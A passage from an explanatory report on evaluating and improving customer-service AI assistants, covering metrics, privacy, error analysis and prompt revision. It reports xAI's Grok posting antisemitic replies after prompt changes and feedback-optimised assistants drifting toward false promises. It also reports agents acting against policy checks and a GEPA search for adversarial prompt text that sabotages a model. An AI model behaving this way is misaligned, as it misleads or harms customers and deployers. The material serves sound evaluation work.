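This was a change to the model's training, which a shop that rents its model can't make. But the shop can make a similar mistake when it chooses between prompts. Suppose it tries a new prompt every week and keeps whichever gets the most thumbs up. A prompt that leads the assistant to write "I'm sure we can make an exception" will probably beat one that leads it to write "I can't promise an exception". Choosing among a few dozen prompts has a much weaker effect than training, so the drift should be slower, but in the same direction.

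The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training, because one of the things OpenAI measured in such tests was thumbs feedback, which it had just used to train the model. If the shop picks a prompt because customers rated it highly, good ratings in the next test don't show that the assistant's answers are correct. The shop needs to check separately for false promises and unjustified refunds. If an experienced support agent thinks the new version sounds wrong, the shop should find examples and write a criterion for the problem before release.

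### How a service measure can improve while service gets worse

Many companies track containment, the share of conversations that end without a human agent. It is easy to measure and closely tied to staff costs. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up after three irrelevant answers counts as a success, just like one whose problem the assistant solved.

Suppose the shop moves its "talk to a person" button to a page that few customers find. The assistant solves as many problems as before, and staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them.

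| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the assistant | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Customer gave up | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Passed to a person | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Containment | 60% | 75% |
| Problems solved in total | 172,000 (86%) | 145,000 (72.5%) |

Containment rises by 15 points, but 27,000 more customers a month are left with an unsolved problem. The software vendor may also benefit. PYMNTS reports that the customer-service software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Under a contract like that, the shop should check whether an abandoned chat counts as resolved.

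Higher containment can also accompany better service. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared a new referral-program assistant with an older bot that followed fixed procedures, using about 17,500 conversations for each. The new assistant raised containment from 63.3% to 80.8%. The researchers checked this improvement against repeat contacts and reviews by experts who didn't know which system had produced each conversation.

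| | Older bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Expert found at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer returned within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Answered the survey | 10.1% | 8.8% |

The share of conversations with an error fell by almost two-thirds, but satisfaction was slightly lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A shop that looked only at ratings would have concluded that the new assistant was no better. Looking only at containment would have led it to the right conclusion, but containment would have looked just as good if customers had given up.

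Counting handoffs can also mislead if the shop counts the wrong event. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test in which a new version of an assistant cut the share of replies offering to connect users to a person from 9.56% to 2.49%, while the handoff rate fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A team that counted offers as handoffs would have greatly overstated the drop.

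According to Brinsa, New York City's proposed rules would require businesses to compile two figures at least once a year: the number of automated conversations resolved without a transfer to a person, and the number involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a useful check on the first, although it misses customers who never come back.

### Privacy and the limits of the log

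To count repeat contacts, the shop must store something that identifies each customer. The conversations also often contain details the shop doesn't need. A customer explaining a late return might mention an illness, a divorce or a relative's address.

If the shop serves customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for storing conversations. The shop may keep only the personal data needed for that purpose and must delete it when the need ends. The law sets no standard retention period, so the shop has to choose one and be able to justify it. Some details should never be stored, such as card security codes, which payment-card rules forbid merchants from keeping after a payment is authorized. Customers sometimes type these codes into a chat, so a filter should remove them before the message reaches the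 log. The model provider also receives the conversations, so the shop should check how long its contract lets the provider keep them.

For most reviews, staff don't need to know who the customer is. The shop can pseudonymise the records, which means replacing identifying details with codes and keeping the key to those codes separately. Here is how it might store Ana's conversation:

| Original | Copy for review |
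|---|---|
| Ana Reyes | Customer 7F3A |
| Daniel Reyes, who paid | Person 2 |
| Order 48213 | Order K19 |
| Delivered October 3; message sent November 3 | Delivered on day 0; message sent on day 31 |

Ana keeps the same code in later conversations, so the shop can still count her repeat contacts. The codes should be random. If the shop made them by running each email address through a standard public formula, anyone with a list of addresses could do the same and match the results. Ana might still be recognizable from her story, and the shop can look her up with the key, so its copy remains personal data under the GDPR. She can generally ask to see it or have it deleted.

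Removing too much from a conversation can hide the fault. If the shop's software deleted every date, a reviewer couldn't tell whether Ana wrote on day 30 or day 31. If it replaced both names with "[NAME]", nobody would notice that the assistant had given Ana her brother's details. A reviewer may also need the real order number to check what the database contained. For serious cases, the shop can let a few employees use the key and record each use.

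Deleting traces early causes a different problem, because a company may need them to check a later complaint. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake about three months after Moffatt's conversation. A company that deleted every trace after 60 days would have had no record of its own by then. Companies could keep disputed conversations longer and delete the rest on schedule.

The shop may also have to remove a test case copied from a real conversation if the customer asks for their data to be deleted. It can avoid this by rewriting the case with an invented customer, order and backstory while keeping the details that caused the failure, such as the gift and the 31 days.

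## Reviewing conversations and tracing errors to their causes

Ratings and complaints cover only a small and unrepresentative share of the shop's conversations, so someone has to read some of the rest. One way to do this is error analysis, in which reviewers read a sample of traces, describe each failure in their own words, group similar descriptions, and count how many fall into each group. The counts help the shop decide what to fix first, and the traces help it work out which part to change.

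### Error analysis step by step

hamel.dev recommends starting with about 100 varied traces. A support expert reads them and notes anything that made the assistant less useful, even if the model was not to blame. If the assistant says that a parcel has shipped but has no way to fetch a tracking link, the expert writes that down too. A detailed checklist can get in the way at this stage, because reviewers tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

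When a conversation goes wrong in several places, the expert notes the first failure, which may have caused the others. For example, the assistant might tell a customer on day 20 that the return period is 14 days and then refuse her refund. The expert should write "gave a 14-day return period", because the refusal follows from that. If the assistant also ignores her request to speak to a person, that needs its own note, since correcting the return period would not fix it.

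The expert then groups similar notes into kinds of failure and counts each kind. A language model can help group the notes and search for more examples, but hamel.dev advises annotating at least 30 traces by hand first so that the model's guesses don't bias the expert. The review can stop when new traces reveal no new kinds of failure. The guide also suggests that the shop rank the problems before looking for their causes, because reviewers who stop to investigate every failure get through fewer conversations.

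The ranking should take account of harm as well as frequency. Suppose the shop reads a random 1% of its traffic, or 2,000 conversations a month, which takes 67 hours at two minutes each. The costs in this example are rough guesses by its support manager:

| Kind of failure | Found in 2,000 | Estimated per month | Cost of each | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded answer | 120 | 12,000 | $0.10 | $1,200 |
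| Ignored request for a person | 30 | 3,000 | $2 | $6,000 |
| Wrong return period | 20 | 2,000 | $4 | $8,000 |
| Undeserved refund | 3 | 300 | $40 | $12,000 |

The rarest failure costs the most, but its estimate is the least certain because it is based on only three cases. The true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 880 a month, which would cost between $2,500 and $35,000. The shop should look for more of these refunds before deciding how much to spend on preventing them. Some failures, such as showing one customer another's card details, deserve attention after a single case.

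Because products and customers change, hamel.dev suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks and after any significant change, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between.

### Random and targeted samples

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how common each failure is, but it can easily miss rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations affects about 20 of the shop's customers a month. If the shop reviews 2,000 random conversations a month, the chance that a month's sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. At that rate, the shop would take five and a half months on average to find its first case.

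Reviewers can find more failures by choosing conversations that look suspicious, such as those that are very long, repeat tool calls, or were flagged by a judge. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested this on τ-bench in *Signals*. They drew 100 conversations at random, 100 with at least ten customer messages, and 100 selected by simple rules. The rules detected signs such as rephrased questions, near-identical replies, requests for a person, and tool calls that failed or looped. Three annotators judged whether each conversation gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the assistant, without knowing how it had been chosen.

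They found such ideas in 54% of the random conversations, 74% of the long ones, and 82% of those the rules picked. For retail cases alone, the figures were 35%, 66%, and 78%. The overall difference between long and rule-picked conversations was small enough to be chance, so a shop could get much of the benefit by sorting its conversations by length. The rules do not detect wrong answers in fluent, friendly conversations. The customers were simulated, and real ones may show frustration differently.

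A targeted review can miss most errors, as an example from another field shows. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from clinical-trial reports and sends people the items on which its two extraction programs disagree. These made up 15.6% of the items but contained 40% of the errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would have contained only about 16%. The other 60% of the errors were in items that nobody checked.

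The shop can combine the two approaches. In this example, its rules flag 10,000 conversations a month, and staff read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the others:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Each failure represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 190,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 190 | 1,900 |

As with a test set weighted toward hard cases, the raw failure rate (210 of 2,000, or 10.5%) is far higher than the rate across all traffic. Staff can correct it by weighting each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. A conversation from the flagged group had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts as 10, while one from the other group counts as 190. The weighted estimate is 3,900 failures, or just under 2%. *PinSieve* (2026) uses this correction for a system that screens images and text for low quality,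 where people audit only some of the items the system passes automatically.

If staff read only flagged conversations, they would miss the other 1,900 failures, and weighting could not correct for this. The mixed sample is also better at finding rare problems. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, or 20 times a month. If the rules flag half of those cases, the shop has about a 67% chance of reading at least one of the 20 that month, up from 18%.

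### Finding the first error

Once the shop has chosen a problem to fix, it has to find the cause, which may lie several steps before the mistake the customer saw. A reviewer can read the trace from the beginning and check what each part received and returned. The first part that received correct information and returned something wrong is the most likely cause.

Language models can help trace errors to their causes, but they are not yet reliable at it. In *AgentTrace* (2026), 47.4% of a model's mistakes in finding the cause of a failure came from choosing the step where the error became visible. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), Raj, Lee and colleagues tested whether models could identify the critical step that people had marked in each of 29 failed retail conversations. GPT-5.5 identified it in 9 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 12.

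Raj and colleagues also tried telling the models to keep challenging their answers and to look for evidence they had not read. This helped with very long records, where models tend to settle early on a plausible cause. On the retail conversations, which were short enough to read at once, the scores fell to 7 for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Opus. The sample is too small to show that the method does harm, but repeatedly asking a model whether it is sure seems unlikely to help with a typical support chat.

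Narrower questions may be more useful. *SkillForge* (2026), a study of cloud technical support, checks each bad case separately for faults in knowledge, tool use, clarifying questions and style. It considers style only if the content is correct. For the shop, this would keep a reviewer from blaming an assistant's curt tone when the problem was that it never asked for the order number.

### CARE: continuous inspection at Keeta

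In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, continuously reviews conversations and traces errors to their causes. Keeta's assistant handles problems such as missing items, late deliveries and refunds in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4, which it rented, with a smaller model of its own. It first trained that model on past conversations, then retrained it five times, mainly on corrections of the model's own mistakes. A company that rents its model cannot copy the retraining, but it can use Keeta's method of confirming failures and assigning them to causes.

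Keeta inspects conversations around the clock with an outside model, so that its own model never judges itself. A screening step ranks conversations by how suspicious they look. Low ratings and requests for a person can raise a conversation's rank but do not prove that the assistant failed. Keeta then analyzes the most suspicious conversations more closely, along with borderline ones and some that look harmless or unusual. Without this last group, the screening would keep finding kinds of failure that were already known.

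The analysis covers what the customer wanted, which procedure the assistant followed, what it did or promised, and whether that broke a rule. It must link each conclusion to evidence in the trace. A separate reviewer then checks the analysis against the policy and decides whether the case is a failure, expected behavior, or inconclusive. Neither the analyst nor the reviewer learns which model produced the conversation or how other systems scored it, because either could influence the verdict. Cases that Keeta cannot confirm do not become training material.

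Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why this care is needed. In one, a frustrated customer wanted a refund for a cancelled order. The assistant never gave a refund status, and the screen showed an order from a different merchant. The assistant was following its procedure, although the conversation looked like a failure. The customer had not yet selected an order, so the assistant could only ask for one, and the order on the screen was just the system's first suggestion. The reviewer rejected the initial analysis and, after a correction, accepted the conversation as expected behavior.

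In the other conversation, the customer named the merchant, but the assistant looked up an order from a different one. The assistant acknowledged the customer's correction, yet the next screen still showed the wrong order. The customer confirmed it anyway and ended up with a human agent, and the assistant never checked the right order. The inspection confirmed this as a failure, but the tool that identifies the current order had also kept returning the wrong one, so the model may not have been the only cause.

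A further step, attribution, identifies what caused each mistake. It uses the full trace, the instructions the model had at the time, and any recent changes to them. Where possible, Keeta reruns the conversation with only one part changed. It retrains the model only when the model itself made the mistake. Business staff rewrite faulty procedures and prompts, engineers repair tools, and Keeta changes the inspection if the inspection was wrong. If Keeta cannot isolate one cause, it records several or marks the cause as unknown.

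To correct a model mistake, Keeta cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. Another model writes the smallest correction that relies only on what the assistant could have known at that point, and a separate check accepts or rejects it. The final round of training used 280 of these corrections. Keeta then tests the new version on 559 simulated cases, where its combined score for passing cases and avoiding confirmed failures must at least match that of the version in use. The new version must also compare well with GPT-5.4 when serving real customers, and a person must approve it before Keeta promotes it.

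| | First version | After five rounds | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures, simulated cases | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Simulated cases passed | 93.0% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.57 points | +1.73 points | – |

Confirmed failures fell impressively, to 11 of the 559 simulated cases (1.97%), but this is not a failure rate for real customers. It is also a lower bound, because the inspection counts only failures that were selected for analysis and then confirmed. Keeta also changed the software around the model between rounds, so the retraining may not explain all of the improvement. By the end, Keeta's model had matched GPT-5.4 on satisfaction but had not clearly surpassed it, because the final difference could easily be due to chance.

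A discarded version from the study also had a low confirmed-failure rate, just 1.88%, because it did almost nothing. It handed conversations to a person in the first turn, so it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

Jiang and colleagues do not report how often attribution finds the right cause, which is the main gap for anyone borrowing the method. Given the poor results in Raj and colleagues' tests, the shop should have a person confirm the cause before making an expensive change. Hiding the version from reviewers and allowing a verdict of "inconclusive" would take very little effort.

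### Evidence-in-the-Loop: was the model to blame?

When an assistant gives wrong answers, renting a better model is an obvious thing to try. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, used traces from a financial platform's assistant to check whether that would help. For each question, a search collected 50 help articles, a ranking model put them in order, and a language model chose from the top 20. The researchers followed the correct article through these steps for 309 questions:

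| Position of the correct article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Among the 50 that the search found | 96.76% |
| Among the top 20 after ranking | 95.15% |
| Ranked first | 56.31% |
| Chosen by Qwen3.5-27B | 81.23% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 81.88% |

Changing the language model moved the final accuracy by less than one point, while the ranking put the wrong article first for 44% of questions. Wu and colleagues concluded that ranking was the main bottleneck and retrained the ranking model. On 37 held-out questions, the number with the correct article in first place rose from 21 to 28 (56.76% to 75.68%). A separate set of 409 questions gives firmer evidence, as the share rose from 69.4% to 79.2%.

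The table shows that the language model also contributed to the errors. The correct article was in the top 20 for 95% of questions, but the model chose it for only 81%, so about 14 percentage points of error arose after the model had received the article. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a current one might have done better.

Later results in the same study support this reading. On 200 complete conversations, the better ranking raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%. Training the language model to choose better between articles and clarifying questions raised it to 90.5% with the old ranking, and the two changes together raised it to 92.5%. These gains amount to only 4, 8 and 12 conversations, and Wu and colleagues do not claim they are statistically significant. Even so, the assistant seems to have had at least two weak points, and the first one the team found was not clearly the larger.

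The platform also collects evidence about the causes of errors during handoffs. The human agent sees the articles that the search found and marks any that would have answered the customer. If the right article was found but ranked low, the team can use the case to improve the ranking. If no article covers the question, somebody needs to write one. The shop could do the same without a separate labelling project, because its agents have to find the right answer anyway.

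### Matching the repair to the cause

For the shop, most failures will have one of these causes:

| Cause | Evidence | Proper repair | Likely result of editing the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated article | No document contains the correct answer | Write or correct the article | Customers can still read the wrong page |
| Bad retrieval | The right article exists, but the search missed it or ranked it low | Improve the search, the ranking or the article's title | One question improves, while others with the same fault still fail |
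| Unclear instruction | The model had the right facts, but the instruction allowed two readings | Rewrite the instruction | This is the proper repair |
| Tool fault | The tool returned wrong data or failed | Fix the tool and test it with ordinary code | The assistant works around the fault until somebody fixes the tool |
| Model limit | Facts, tools and instructions were right, but repeated runs still fail | Move the rule into code, hand the case to a person or try another model | Failures may become rarer without stopping |
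| Ambiguous policy | Experienced agents disagree about the right answer | Have the policy's owner decide, then update documents and instructions | Whoever edits the prompt sets the policy by accident |

Editing the prompt is tempting because it takes minutes and often fixes the failed conversation. Suppose the order tool returns the order date instead of the delivery date. A customer orders a kettle on October 1, receives it on October 6 and asks to return it on November 3, 28 days after delivery. The assistant counts 33 days from the order date and refuses. Someone at the shop notices that deliveries take about five days and changes the prompt to allow 35 days from the date the tool returns.

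This customer's return now goes through. But another customer ordered on October 1, received the kettle the next day and writes on November 4, 33 days after delivery. The assistant now wrongly accepts that return too. Once an engineer corrects the tool, every customer will get 35 days instead of 30. Fixing the tool instead would have handled both returns correctly without changing the return rule.

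Sometimes the prompt is at fault. According to hamel.dev, many teams find that their assistant ignores preferences they never wrote down, such as keeping answers short. Wu and colleagues raised their assistant's accuracy on 200 development conversations from 79.0% to 83.5% with three rounds of prompt edits. They chose the edits using those same conversations, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. None of these studies directly compares a prompt edit with another repair for the same failure, and the evidence for fixing the faulty part is mostly examples like the wrong delivery date.

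A failure can also need two fixes. In Keeta's wrong-order conversation, fixing the tool would make the assistant start with the right order, but it might still ignore a customer's correction about something else. The shop can find out by replaying the conversation with only the tool fixed, then trying a similar one in which the customer corrects the delivery address.

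## Revising the prompt

Checking a rewritten instruction takes longer than writing it, because the same instruction governs many conversations that were going well.

### A repair by hand

A shop's system prompt includes the rule "never promise a delivery date". A customer asks whether her kettle will arrive before a party on Saturday. The order tool returns the courier's estimate of Friday, and the assistant writes "Yes, you'll have it by Friday", but the kettle arrives on Monday.

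Someone changes the line to "never state a delivery date", and the assistant now handles the party question safely. But when Ana Reyes asks why she can't return her kettle, the assistant won't tell her that it arrived on October 3, so it can't explain why her return period ended on November 2. The shop could repair the line in several ways:

| Form | Wording | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exception | "Never state a delivery date, except when explaining the return period." | Fails again when a customer asks which day a missing parcel was marked as delivered |
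| General rule with its reason | "Parcels often arrive later than the courier estimates, and customers plan around what you tell them. Give estimates as estimates. You may state the dates of past deliveries." | Relies on the model's judgment |
| Example | "If a customer asks about Saturday, answer: 'The courier estimates Friday, but that can change.'" | The model may copy the example when the courier has given no estimate |

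The general rule is the best choice here because the reason given for it also covers questions that nobody listed, such as whether to take Friday off work to receive the parcel. A narrow exception is better when the policy contains an arbitrary exception, such as a product line that customers can't return, because the model could not work that out from a reason. An example is most useful for tone and format, which are hard to describe.

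Researchers have seen a prompt fix break similar cases in the same way. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested a prompt that told models to point out conflicting instructions and ask which one to follow. The models did so, but also began asking for clarification when nothing conflicted. Before rerunning its whole test set, the shop should therefore try each new wording on a few similar conversations that need the opposite behavior.

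### Why prompts grow, and what growth does

The shop's better wording replaced one sentence with three. Most fixes make the prompt longer, and few people are willing to delete a line when they no longer know which failure it prevents. Over time, several people add rules without rereading the rest.

Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, audited the 1,490-line prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used in February 2026. One part told the model to "ALWAYS use" a to-do-list tool, while the instructions for saving finished code said never to use it. Mason found four such contradictions and 13 rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. Duplicates are a risk even when they agree. If the shop's return rule appears three times and someone updates only two of the copies for Christmas, the prompt will contradict itself. Mason studied only the prompt's text, so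 the audit doesn't show how often the contradictions caused mistakes. But checks like this are cheap. Having language models read this prompt and two competitors' prompts cost about 27 cents.

Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number rises. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and checked every rule with code. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed all the rules, for three of the models:

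| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Part of this decline is arithmetic. A model that independently follows each rule 99% of the time will follow all of 80 rules in only 45% of its answers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that success on single instructions stayed fairly steady as the number of instructions rose, while success on all of them together fell. Sonnet 5's score fell further than this arithmetic predicts. Its score with ten rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would have scored 77% with 40 rules, but it scored 23.8%, even though the added rules were individually easier. With more rules, the model either followed each one less reliably or had more trouble satisfying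 them together.

A prompt with 80 rules may still work for the shop, because only a handful of them apply when a customer asks about a cracked kettle, whereas all of Eliav's rules applied to every essay. Formatting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little consistent difference, although Gemini did much worse with prose and tables when there were 40 or more rules.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions at random to test how they interfere with each other. The average share followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. In one answer, GPT-5-mini obeyed a request for JSON, a data format, which made it impossible to follow four other instructions, and the output contained no warning of this. Some of the decline was unavoidable because random combinations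 can include contradictions, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. But some pairs that a model could have satisfied together also failed more often than their separate success rates predicted. The paper puts these at about 12% of the possible pairs, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Because the estimate lies outside the interval, it is best read as "up to about a tenth".

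Small changes in wording can also affect a model's performance. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test that gave a model credit for a task only if it also succeeded on reworded versions. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, the smallest drop among the models tested. In another study in the review, compliance with a single instruction fell by more than 11% by the end of a 50-turn conversation. In a third, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. The shop's software reassembles the whole text at every turn, so it could easily put one or two crucial rules at the end.

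### Cutting a prompt down

By July 2026, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its strongest models. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explained the change in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Shihipar said the old prompt had constrained the models too much, and that removing examples helped because the models' own ideas were more creative. The team also added more context and removed many "do not do this" instructions. He said models act on these instructions very strongly and get confused if a user later asks for something the prompt forbids.

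Wu described a rule that was right about 90% of the time. It told Claude Code always to verify changes to a website's interface, which was wasteful when a user only wanted to replace some text. The team rewrote the rule to explain why interface changes are hard to check from the code alone, and to ask for a test after larger ones. Wu criticised the new version too, because it doesn't say what counts as a large change.

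Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which is similar. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut the amount of text processed by 41% to 66%. Both companies were describing their own coding products, and neither published a comparison that outsiders could check. Customer service also has more arbitrary rules than coding, and a model can't work out from context that the shop allows 30 days rather than 14.

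The complaint about prohibitions is consistent with a study in Kutomanov's review if models follow prohibitions too rigidly. The study found that models kept following prohibitions even when a second task made them stop following other instructions. In Ana's case, the assistant followed the shop's ban on stating delivery dates so strictly that it gave her no explanation.

Cutting the wrong line can do more harm than leaving clutter. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) removed a clause that named the team responsible for one kind of support request, so the right response was to leave the team blank or hand the request to a person. Agents from six of the seven model developers failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team mentioned only in an outdated note and told the customer so. Adding irrelevant pages did much less harm to accuracy, although with them one model cost four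 times as much per ticket as a competitor. The shop should start by deleting duplicates, outdated notes and advice that a good model doesn't need. It should keep the facts of its policy and add an instruction to hand a request to a person when the policy doesn't cover it.

The right length also depends on the model. Anthropic still gives its older models the full Claude Code prompt. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize long lists of instructions by merging those that overlapped and stating which takes priority when two conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's rate of following instructions by 11 percentage points but made no clear difference to Sonnet's. But a change of model doesn't always require a new prompt. Nubank needed to add only one instruction when it moved to GPT-5.

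### Prompt parts and the Grok incident

A long prompt is easier to maintain when it is split into parts, such as returns, refunds, handoffs and tone. Each part has an owner, a version number and a short note of the failures it addresses. The shop's software joins the parts before each conversation and can leave out the returns part when a customer asks about a late parcel. If a new returns rule causes trouble, the shop can restore the old version of that part without losing last week's improvement to the handoff rule. Anthropic goes further with Claude Code's prompt and requires its owner's approval for every change.

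But parts that work separately can still fail together. Mason found that the bugs in the prompt for Google's Gemini CLI, another coding assistant with a modular prompt, came from interactions between the parts. The shop could have the same problem if its tone part required short replies and its returns part required a full explanation. It should test both the changed part and the assembled prompt, and save the assembled text in every trace.

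xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X when they mention it. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in full on the page *groks instructies*, a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7, 2025, accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt without changing the underlying model. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI disabled Grok at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

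To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, in which testers remove part of a system and see what changes. It blamed three of the 11 added instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which sound almost harmless, were to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". In a hateful thread, matching the tone meant producing more hate. xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to reinforce whatever the users in a thread already believed.

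A shop could write "match the customer's tone" in its assistant's prompt. This instruction would be harmless with a cheerful customer, but it could cause serious harm if a customer insulted the courier's ethnicity. Tests that include only polite conversations would not reveal this problem.

xAI wrote that it normally tested Grok's system prompt against the range of people who use X before a release. The statement doesn't say whether this update went through those tests. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the replies, and added monitoring and checks before release. Its account is plausible, but xAI had an interest in blaming a few old lines, and it did not publish the results of its ablations.

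### Moving a rule into code

Code should enforce a rule, instead of relying on the model to follow it, if the software can check the rule with data it already has and a violation would be costly. The $50 refund limit meets both conditions.

The refund tool enforces the $50 limit by adding up earlier refunds on the order and rejecting any request that would take the total above $50. The error message should include the next step for the model, such as "over the limit, hand over to a human agent". The prompt should still mention the limit, because otherwise the assistant might offer an $80 refund and then have to take it back. For other rules, the shop can use a tool permission. For example, its software can leave the refund tool out of the list it sends to the model until the customer has logged in.

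A model given the right policy may not follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested support agents on a case where a business customer wanted a refund after an outage. The policy required the agent to offer a 30-day extension first and then, if the customer declined, a 50% credit. Three versions of the agent each retrieved the policy in all 30 trials but recorded the required credit in only 20, 14 and 20.

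Longer policies and tasks are harder still. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, a mistake that code can prevent. The tasks took about 30 tool calls on average, far more than a typical refund needs, so the shop's assistant should do better.

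*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied code-based checks to the airline and retail cases of τ²-bench. The agent keeps the written policy in its prompt, and a separate program blocks tool calls that break a formal version of it, such as those made without the customer's consent. The retail rules rely on the recorded state of each order, but some airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, so a customer who lies could still pass the checks. A shop using such checks would also have to update them whenever its policy changed.

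### GEPA, step by step

A deployer can have a program propose and test new wordings instead of editing the prompt by hand. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes one such method, which Nubank used to improve its judges' prompts. The method changes only the prompt, so it works with a rented model.

The deployer supplies a starting prompt, a way to score answers, and a set of cases divided into two groups. The program uses feedback cases to find mistakes and selection cases to compare prompts. It begins by scoring the starting prompt on all the selection cases, and then repeats these steps:

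1. Choose one of the prompts found so far.
2. Run it on a small batch of feedback cases and collect the traces, the scores and any written comments from the grader.
3. Give all of this to a language model, which looks for the causes of the mistakes and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. Discard it unless its score is higher.
5. Score a prompt that survives on all the selection cases and add it to the collection.

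When its budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the selection cases.

The first step differs from the obvious approach of always improving the current best prompt. Suppose the shop has three prompts and four selection cases:

| Case | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Late parcel | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gift return | Pass | Fail | Fail |
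| Request for a person | Fail | Fail | Pass |

GEPA drops B because A passes everything that B passes and more. It keeps C, the worst on average, because only C handles the request for a person. A leads on three cases and C on one, so GEPA chooses A three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter. This preserves a useful idea that the best prompt lacks. On four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

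Across the study's six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, an older method that also adds worked examples to the prompt, reached 58.7. With GEPA, the score rose from 38 to 69 on a task that required finding facts in several documents, but only from 47.8 to 52.7 on a test of following precise instructions. None of the tasks involved customer service. One of the starting prompts in the document task was a single line specifying which fields to produce, so a company that has already spent months on its prompt should expect a smaller gain.

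Deployers can afford the search. With Qwen3 8B, it took an average of 3,936 runs per task, mostly to score prompts on the selection cases. At Red Hat's 3 cents a conversation, that would cost the shop about $118, not counting the model that writes the revisions. Supplying enough correctly labelled cases is harder. With only a few, the search will probably find a prompt that fits them but does no better with customers.

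Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. One prompt, with stray facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its answer by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of replacing it with a number. Ordinary clutter should do much less damage, because the researchers were searching for the worst case. But the result suggests that a shop should rerun its tests even after adding a sentence that seems irrelevant.

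### LinkedIn's genetic algorithm and live test

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn searches for prompts automatically and uses them with real customers. The company rented GPT-4o-mini for its support assistant. Revising the prompt by hand for one line of business could take weeks, so the team built a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates and combines them.

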